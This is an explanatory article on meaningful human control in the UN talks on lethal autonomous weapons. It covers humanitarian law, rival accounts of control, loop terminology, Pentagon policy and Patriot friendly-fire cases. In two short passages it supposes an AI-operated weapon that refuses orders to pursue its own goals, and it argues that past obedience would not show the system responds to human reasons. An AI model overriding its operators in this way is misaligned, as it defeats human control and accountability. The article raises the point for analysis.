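# Meaningful human control in international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons

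## What is being negotiated, and by whom?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules. Much of the argument has been about "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough power over it, to be responsible for its attacks.

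There is no treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) yet, and strictly speaking nobody has been negotiating one. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government delegations, the expert group, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) recalls. An "instrument" can be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration, so governments have been drafting the contents of a document without having agreed what kind of document it will be.

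### Which weapons the talks concern

The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how it looks or how sophisticated its software is. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radar signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored pattern called the target profile. The user knows the profile but does not choose the particular person or object that will match it, and probably won't know exactly when or where the strike will come. Most of the legal problems arise from this gap in the user's knowledge.

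The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although they contain no artificial intelligence. After a soldier lays a mine, the weight of a person or vehicle sets it off, and weight is its entire target profile. A warship's close-in missile defence is far more complex but is also an autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, aims and fires without waiting for approval of each shot, while a sailor watches and can stop it. A radar-seeking loitering munition circles over an area until it picks up the signal of an enemy radar, then dives on the source. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of target, and the munition selects the individual radar.

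Autonomous weapons are already in service, mostly within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally aim them at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, keep most of them away from civilians, and supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and their effects led to separate treaties. The worry in Geneva is that armed forces follow these limits only out of habit, and are now investing in AI for targeting, in swarms and in offensive weapons with a wider range of targets.

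A remotely piloted drone falls outside the ICRC's definition, which depends only on who or what selects the target and applies the force. The drone's pilot does both, even from another continent. The drone still falls outside the definition if it has autopilot or fires a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. A software change could bring it within the definition, though, and some existing systems have both a manual and an autonomous mode.

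Software that only recommends targets is outside the scope too. The Romanian news site Prompt Media gives the best-known examples, Lavender and The Gospel, in *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). According to journalists' investigations, the Israeli military used them to draw up lists of people and objects to attack in Gaza. A person still had to order each strike. The article also warns that operators may come to approve such recommendations automatically. If they do, the formal distinction between recommending a target and selecting one would mean little in practice.

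Delegations have also argued about exactly which weapons count as LAWS. The expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised LAWS as systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Acheson (2026) recorded a dispute over the word "identify" in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, a report for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Each verb adds a condition, so a weapon that chose among targets that people had identified beforehand could arguably fall outside this characterisation.

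### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and the parties to the CCW agree that it applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or helpless from wounds. A target's status can change quickly, which is a problem for a weapon with a fixed target profile. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine, which remains a military objective, with a utility truck that soldiers are using temporarily, because trucks of the same shape may be carrying civilians away from the fighting. The problem is worse with people, because a soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to raise one can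 produce similar sensor readings.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander must judge this before the attack, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Destroying a radar may be proportionate in an empty field but excessive beside a block of flats, and the user of a loitering munition may not know in advance where the radar it strikes will be.

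The duty to take precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC concludes from this that if another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, this duty may require the commander to use that weapon instead.

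Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins, and so about when people must make these judgements. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that began when the weapon was activated, because that is the last moment at which a person necessarily makes a decision. On this view, the user must make the judgements in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a city for a week. It is feasible only with tight limits on place, duration and type of target, which is why such limits recur in proposals for new rules.

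Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Machine learning makes this duty harder to fulfil because a system may change after it has been reviewed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a state must repeat the review if later learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Even conscientious reviews could reach opposite conclusions, because each state reviews its own weapons and states disagree about what international humanitarian law requires of autonomous ones.

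All these duties fall on people and on states. The rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine cannot hold an obligation or stand trial for breaking one. Digital Watch's online overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, records that in 2020 the expert group considered a sentence saying that IHL binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". In the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group agreed by consensus that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL, and that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts whatever weapon it used.

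The rules are written for weapons that do what their users set them to do or, at worst, break down. The negotiators did not set out to answer whether the rules would also work against a weapon operated by an AI that refuses orders in pursuit of other goals.

### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW consists of a short framework convention and five protocols, which contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol, and one on LAWS would be the sixth. States join the protocols separately. The UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, shows 128 parties to the convention but only 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers. All five permanent members of the UN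 Security Council have joined the convention, but Iran, North Korea and Indonesia have not.

Supporters of new rules often cite the laser protocol. In 1995 the parties banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and UNODA presents this as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon. The ICRC argues that such early bans succeed because no army has to give up anything it already owns. This argument is persuasive for some future weapons, such as autonomous systems that hunt people, but less so for autonomous weapons as a whole, because many navies already rely on automatic missile defence.

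Mines are a less encouraging precedent. The CCW's parties restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most states still thought the rules on anti-personnel mines were too weak, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those mines completely in a treaty outside the CCW.

The consensus rule is part of the reason for going outside the CCW. A decision there passes only if no party objects, so one state can block what all the others want. In 2021, the expert group held three sessions but could not agree on any conclusions, so its chair annexed a summary of the discussion instead. Even an agreed report may do little more than list rival positions. The 2022 report includes among the options both a binding treaty and the view that no further legal measures are needed.

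Campaigners blame the consensus rule for years of stalemate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" it. The rule's purpose is to make participation acceptable to governments that would stay away if decisions were made by majority vote. Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That statement probably reflects both commitment to the forum and satisfaction with having a veto.

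### Who can do what

The members of the expert group (formally the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS) are delegations that represent their governments rather than independent experts, though they bring legal, military and technical advisers. The group can draft text and make recommendations by consensus, but it cannot adopt a treaty or extend its own mandate. Attendance is uneven, with 73 parties taking part in 2022, so consensus in practice means that no party present objected.

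The parties themselves make the decisions, at a Review Conference every five years and at ordinary meetings in between. They can adopt a protocol, order negotiations on one, or have the expert group continue its work. The consensus rule applies at these meetings too.

Every UN member, including the states outside the CCW, has a seat on the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee approves resolutions by majority vote before the full Assembly adopts them. These resolutions do not bind governments and cannot alter the CCW, but they can show how isolated the objectors are. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee text that called for negotiations, according to the Turkish outlet A News in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Assembly could also open its own treaty talks, in which no single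 state would have a veto, but it could not make the major military powers join the resulting treaty.

The ICRC takes part in the expert group's meetings, submits working papers and proposes wording, but it has no say in the decision. Nor do the campaign groups, most of which work through the coalition Stop Killer Robots, whose members include Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. They address delegates, organise side events and track states' positions. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. Governments control the groups' access to the talks. After the Review Conference of November 2026, A News reported the coalition's complaint that delegations had shut observers and civil society out of many of the discussions.

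### The talks in dates

The CCW's parties put the subject on their agenda in 2013, and the first informal meeting of experts followed in 2014. In 2016 a Review Conference set up the expert group, which held its first session on 13–17 November 2017. In November 2023 the parties gave the group the mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The group adopted those elements by consensus on 4 September 2026 and passed them to the Review Conference that opened on 16 November. That conference ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of 21 November. It decided that the group should develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take.

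## What does meaningful human control mean?

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to a promise by the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 doctrine note, in which the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry considered this entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of IHL.

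Article 36 is a British organisation that works on weapons law and is named after the weapons-review rule in Additional Protocol I. It objected that the minister's promise excluded almost nothing, because someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission and so, loosely speaking, every weapon is under human control. The organisation asked Britain to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed what that would require. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

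Two arguments support this list. The first is that a person who fires without knowing what the weapon will hit has started a process but not decided its result, and cannot weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. The second is that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction, as Article 36 (2015) put it in a briefing for British members of parliament. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, illustrates this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a bulb lights up. Each press fires a weapon, so the person fires every shot without deciding anything. The second argument matters in the negotiations because it rules out the easiest way of complying with a rule on human control, which is to put a person in front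 of a screen and change nothing else.

The phrase spread quickly. According to Horowitz and Scharre, it was already a major theme at the first informal meeting of experts under the CCW in May 2014. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong early supporters of human control over individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the term. It also raises the question of whether people should control the whole weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. Many governments supported the phrase without answering that question.

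### Roff and Moyes: four elements

The political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, wrote a fuller account, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, for the CCW meeting of April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that people broadly reject the use of force by a machine under no human control, and that mindless button-pressing does not count as control. They treat control as a matter of degree and describe four things that increase it.

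The technology should be predictable within known limits, reliable and transparent. If it breaks down, it should not cause a catastrophe. A user should be able to find out which goals and subgoals the system is pursuing and how it reached a decision, through an interface suited to real users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory.

The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A weapon that behaves identically every time can still surprise a commander who knows nothing about the area where it is operating, so engineers alone cannot guarantee predictability.

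The next requirement is timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention. A person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still current, and there should be some way to intervene afterwards. However, Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off would therefore satisfy the intervention requirement even if no person could reach the weapon.

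Finally, meaningful human control requires accountability to a certain standard. People and the organisations that produce the weapon must expect consequences for what they do and what they fail to do.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements before, during and after the fighting, but they locate the essential decision at the tactical level. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by approving it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order and a fresh legal judgement. They admit that the law does not define where one attack ends and another begins. An attack can include several objects, and it is partly an open question how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. They also decline to set a minimum for any of the four elements, because they regard how much control is enough as a political choice.

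### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), approaches control through moral responsibility. It borrows John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go outside and help an injured person but be unable to do it. That person is excused because the mechanism does not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the person's mind to include the weapon, the interface and the rest of the system through which the person acts.

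Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the weapon would have behaved differently if the facts, or the reasons of the people behind it, had been different. A good record does not prove that it would. The two philosophers describe an image classifier that had learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly without fail. It relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

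The same reasoning applies to an AI that refuses its operators' orders to pursue other goals. Such a system fails the tracking condition by definition, but it might have obeyed every order until then. That obedience would not prove that it responded to human reasons, just as the classifier's results did not prove that it recognised wolves. The requirement that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" is therefore the demanding part of the condition.

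"Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Tracing fails if one person meets only the first condition and another meets only the second. For example, programmers may know the weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon for lack of training. Although nobody has acted in bad faith, the result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

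The account does not require a person to approve each strike shortly before it happens, which many campaigners would dislike. A commander who is far from the strike in time and space can be in control if the system reliably acts in line with that commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that any robot then available could do this in an unstructured environment, but they allowed that future weapons might in suitable operations.

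### One munition, two hours, 100 square kilometres

The two accounts are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours and dive on the first enemy air-defence radar it detects. Intelligence reports suggest that the area contains three such radars, all of them mobile.

The technology could do fairly well on the four elements of Roff and Moyes. Engineers can measure which signals the seeker responds to and how often it misses, and can make the munition disable itself if it finds no target. Information is the weak point, because the commander knows the purpose and, with training, the weapon, but also has to know the surroundings of every place where a radar might switch on during the next two hours. Article 36 (2016), in a background paper by Moyes, states the general rule that in environments of equal complexity,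 a larger area and a longer duration necessarily mean less control. One hundred square kilometres of open sea may be acceptable, but the same area of suburbs contains far too many people and buildings for any commander to assess in advance.

Timeliness gets worse during the flight. The intelligence may be ten minutes old at launch, but by the end it is more than two hours old, and a mobile radar could have moved into a school yard. With a radio link, the commander can call the munition off if someone is watching and the enemy is not jamming the link. Without a link, the only intervention left is a timer that ends the mission. One person ordered the launch, but an inquiry into accountability might also have to examine the intelligence staff and the manufacturer.

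It is also unclear how many attacks the commander has decided on. The munition can strike only once, but the decision to launch covers three possible targets several kilometres apart, each with its own surroundings. The commander would therefore have to make three proportionality judgements and hope that no unknown fourth radar appears. Article 36 discusses a similar case, in which a weapon strikes the vehicles of a group that is spread over a wider and wider area, and concludes that the law alone does not determine at what point the commander understands too little.

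The tracking condition concerns how the munition would behave if circumstances were different. If the commander's reason for the strike is to blind the enemy's air defences, a seeker that homes in on military radar signals responds to that reason indirectly, using the signal as a proxy. The proxy fails if a civilian radar transmits a similar signal, an ambulance stops beside the target, or the crew surrenders and leaves the radar running. In each case the commander would want the munition to hold off, but it would attack anyway. The same would happen if a ceasefire began forty minutes into the flight and there were no radio link, because the munition's behaviour would not change with the commander's reasons.

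One remedy is better sensors, and another is to use the munition only where these situations will not arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that has none. Likewise, the munition may be under control in an empty stretch of desert. Tracing depends on whether the commander has learned what the engineers know about the seeker, for example that it confuses two types of radar. If nobody passed this on, no single person both understands the danger and expects to answer for it.

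The two accounts therefore mostly agree about this weapon. Under both, humans would have meaningful control if it were sent for fifteen minutes over a few square kilometres of known, empty ground, but not if it were sent for two hours over a town, however good its software. The accounts differ in what an inspector would need to examine. For Roff and Moyes's list, an inspector would examine the manual, the map, the radio link and the chain of command, all of which an army could check before a mission. For the tracking condition, the inspector would need evidence about how the weapon would behave in circumstances that may never have occurred in testing.

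### Is the term too vague?

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody knows what it requires. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof finds nearly as many understandings of it as there are writers on the subject. She points out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that one state could take the phrase to require informed human approval of every action, another only the power to veto, and another only that a human wrote the program. States with these different interpretations could all agree to the same wording. Some delegations at the 2015 meeting called the concept vague, subjective and unclear. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters disagree about its content.

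Article 36 replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be equally vague until governments said what kind of control they had in mind. "Meaningful" was only meant to show that this work remained to be done. Crootof goes further and sees some advantage in imprecision, because states find it easier to agree on a principle first and argue about its content later. They did this with the right to life, despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. Weapons law already contains open terms, such as "by nature indiscriminate" in the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and these can adapt to future technology.

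The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is easier to defend in a phrase that opens negotiations than in a rule that soldiers must follow. Horowitz and Scharre warned that an undefined phrase could become an empty platitude that appears to solve the problem, or lead to bad policy. Detailed definitions help, but Crootof expects that states would then argue about "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". Commanders already work with open terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", but they have had decades of military manuals and court cases to guide them. A rule on autonomous weapons would start without that guidance.

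### Did earlier weapons meet the standard?

Horowitz and Scharre also object that some definitions describe a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war. They mainly criticize a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group. The statement required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have lacked full awareness of what they were shooting at since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone could not be called back once launched.

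A modern fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the missile to guide itself. At least 30 countries had automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre regard all of these as under human control and base their definition on such cases. Their definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to ensure the action is lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. Under this definition, even a weapon that nobody can recall after launch may be under control if its operator understands how it will behave.

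The objection is stronger against the 2014 statement than against Article 36's original proposal, which asked only for "adequate" information. Horowitz and Scharre themselves prefer that wording. Their comparison with stones and catapults is also limited, because the thrower of a stone has chosen the target and the stone lands within seconds, leaving little time for the situation to change. The loitering munition selects its own target up to two hours after launch. This is why Article 36 argues that a system that operates for longer may need some capacity for timely intervention, although older projectiles never had one.

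CNAS (2015) told the CCW delegates that its analysis of existing weapons did not settle whether meaningful human control was a useful concept or whether they should adopt it.

### More than the law requires, or less?

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of how meaningful human control relates to international humanitarian law. Some people see it as a way to design and use weapons so that their users can comply with existing law. Others see it as an additional requirement, or as one that always existed but didn't need to be stated while humans controlled all weapons. On the second view, a weapon that met the requirements of distinction and proportionality would still be unlawful if people lacked meaningful control over it.

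The demanding view could lead to more civilian deaths if, on principle, it ruled out an autonomous weapon that hit fewer civilians than a human gunner. Horowitz and Scharre consider it impractical to adopt a definition that excludes uncontroversial weapons now in service, including those that make civilian casualties less likely. Defenders of the demanding view point to problems that remain even when a weapon usually complies with the law. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews. An autonomous weapon that malfunctioned could engage many wrong targets before anyone intervened, and there might be nobody responsible for those attacks.

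A weapon can also be under meaningful human control and still be used unlawfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and sends it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it does exactly what the commander wants, and the commander is guilty of an unlawful attack. Crootof would address this by barring anyone from interpreting "meaningful human control" in a way that conflicts with distinction, proportionality or precautions, or from giving it priority over them.

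Article 36 argues that IHL already assumes a human being makes a legal judgement about each attack, because the law's duties fall on people. It fears that autonomy will gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" until one judgement at the start covers a whole operation across a region. It argues that an express requirement of human control would prevent this, and so rejects the choice between adding to the law and restating it. The British doctrine note of 2011 is decent evidence for this position, because in it a government with experienced military lawyers read the existing rules as permitting an aircraft to fire on its own.

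### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The drafts that the CCW's expert group has discussed since 2024 replace "meaningful human control" with compromise wording that became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Replacing "meaningful" with "context-appropriate" and adding "judgement" both affect the meaning.

"Meaningful" implies a threshold below which there is no real control in any circumstances, while "context-appropriate" implies a sliding scale, on which someone has to decide how much control each context requires. The sliding scale fits the evidence that armed forces control torpedoes and rifles differently, and Roff and Moyes's elements also vary with context. But a government could argue that very little control is appropriate for fast missile defence or on a battlefield with heavy jamming. In 2016, Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because the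 word was general rather than tied to context, and suggested something human rather than merely administrative.

The added word, "judgement", appears in US policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement entirely before launch. A commander who studies the map, the intelligence and the seeker's limits, then releases a munition with no radio link, has used a great deal of judgement but has no power over what follows. "Control" suggests that such power continues after launch. UNIDIR described "judgment" as the more passive term, in a passage that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote. Control also depends on judgement, since an operator with an abort switch but no information has no basis for using it. Article 36 argues that people need control to act on the judgement that the law requires of them.

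If "and" joins "control" and "judgement", the text could therefore require more than it did with "control" alone. The expert group's text of July 2024, reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), instead used "or", prohibiting LAWS that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement". A government could claim that this banned only weapons lacking both. Even "and" does not guarantee a power to intervene, because a state may say, as Horowitz and Scharre do, that a trained operator controls a missile by understanding it before firing. To guarantee a working off switch, the text would need a separate requirement.

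Campaigners have mostly not contested the term. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch told the expert group that how the text characterised the required control mattered more than what it was called, and accepted either phrase. It objected that the draft obliged states to preserve human judgement and control but did not expressly prohibit systems that inherently lacked them. It also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that the effects of these weapons be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. That requirement closely matched the first of Roff and Moyes's elements, and without it a commander might have to exercise "context-appropriate" judgement about a weapon that nobody could explain. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, kept the older phrase, "meaningful human control", and described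 users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of it.

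## What separates a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop?

Soldiers, journalists and many diplomats describe human control by saying whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defined the three terms for the policy debate. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction. The vocabulary came from the armed forces. *Losing Humanity* quotes a US Air Force document that predicted people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain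 decisions.

In practice, if the operator does nothing, because they hesitate or lose the radio link, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in the loop.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Nearest Pentagon category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Orders each attack | The weapon holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches and can override | The weapon fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
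| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon | The weapon fires | Autonomous |

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. People often forget this qualification, which did not specify how limited the supervision had to be, either in seconds or by any other measure.

### The Pentagon's categories

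The US Department of Defense issued its own categories in Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. It reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva talks do. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

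The two vocabularies don't match exactly. "Semi-autonomous" includes fire-and-forget missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only what the operator chose. It also includes weapons sent against a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without requiring the operator to pick an individual tank. A general class, such as every tank of one model, does not count as a specific group.

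Readers have disagreed about whether the directive requires a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed the original version as requiring one "for now". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took the opposite view before the directive was reissued. Its *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The text supports CSIS, because it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would make no sense if the department had ruled them out.

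The directive's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies to the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's operating environment.

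A more concrete requirement is that testing, training and tactics must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagement within a period, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The loitering munition sent to search 100 square kilometres for two hours would therefore have to end its search when the time ran out or request new orders. Without a radio link, it could only end the search. The requirement would not stop the munition from diving on the wrong radar after an hour, inside the permitted area, because the munition would not detect the error.

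New autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by intercepting objects in attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

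### Has the directive changed since 2023?

The 2023 text was still in force in mid-2026, when President Trump ordered a new one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year from then on. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so the memorandum neither protects nor abolishes that existing standard.

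A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An Outlook India article from the autumn still described the directive as requiring appropriate human judgement, which is weak evidence that the Pentagon had not replaced it with a very different text.

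### Twenty seconds and ten missiles

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 18 km away, approaching at 900 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. A trained supervisor might use that time to check its speed, height and course, and to stop the ship's defences from firing if something looked wrong. If ten missiles come at once, a supervisor who checks them one after another has two seconds for each.

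The supervisor has less than two seconds per missile, because the ship has to destroy each one well before it arrives. If the interception must take place at least 3.6 km out and the ship's interceptors also average 900 metres per second, an interceptor needs four seconds to reach that distance. The attacking missiles get there 16 seconds after detection, so the ship must launch within 12 seconds of detecting them. That leaves 1.2 seconds for each of the ten missiles, minus the time the radar and display take. The supervisor still formally has a veto, but would have almost no time to examine the evidence before using it.

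The supervisor could stop the whole system with one command. That would help if all ten tracks were false, but if nine were missiles and one was an airliner, halting the defences to save the airliner would let the missiles through. Putting the supervisor in the loop would not create more time either. The ship would then fail by firing too late instead of by firing at the wrong object, so a navy that expects saturation attacks has an obvious reason to prefer keeping the supervisor on the loop.

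Some existing weapons can act within seconds. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany's Mantis could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometres away. The operator "only has to monitor" it, and the available sources did not make clear whether the operator could also override it. Accounts of the American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, differ about the category it belongs to. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which would put that person in the loop. The military writer Peter W. Singer describes a veto that the operator has half a second to use, which would put the operator on the loop.

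Using a weapon with a short reaction time is not necessarily reckless. Crews do not approve each strike by warships' missile defences, but the ICRC's Laurent Gisel considers the risks relatively limited because these systems work on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures, according to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, a rewrite of an AFP interview. Humans exercise judgement by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at. This is also the best argument for the Pentagon's exemption, even though it gives the lightest review to the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to react.

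### What supervisors do in practice

Supervisors with more time can still fail, and the standard example involves the Patriot air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The battery's crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably also failed.

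On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officers had ordered the launchers to be made ready, not to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. The crew that shot down the Tornado had accepted the computer's wrong identification, while the crew that shot down the F/A-18 did not realise that making the launchers ready would allow the system to fire.

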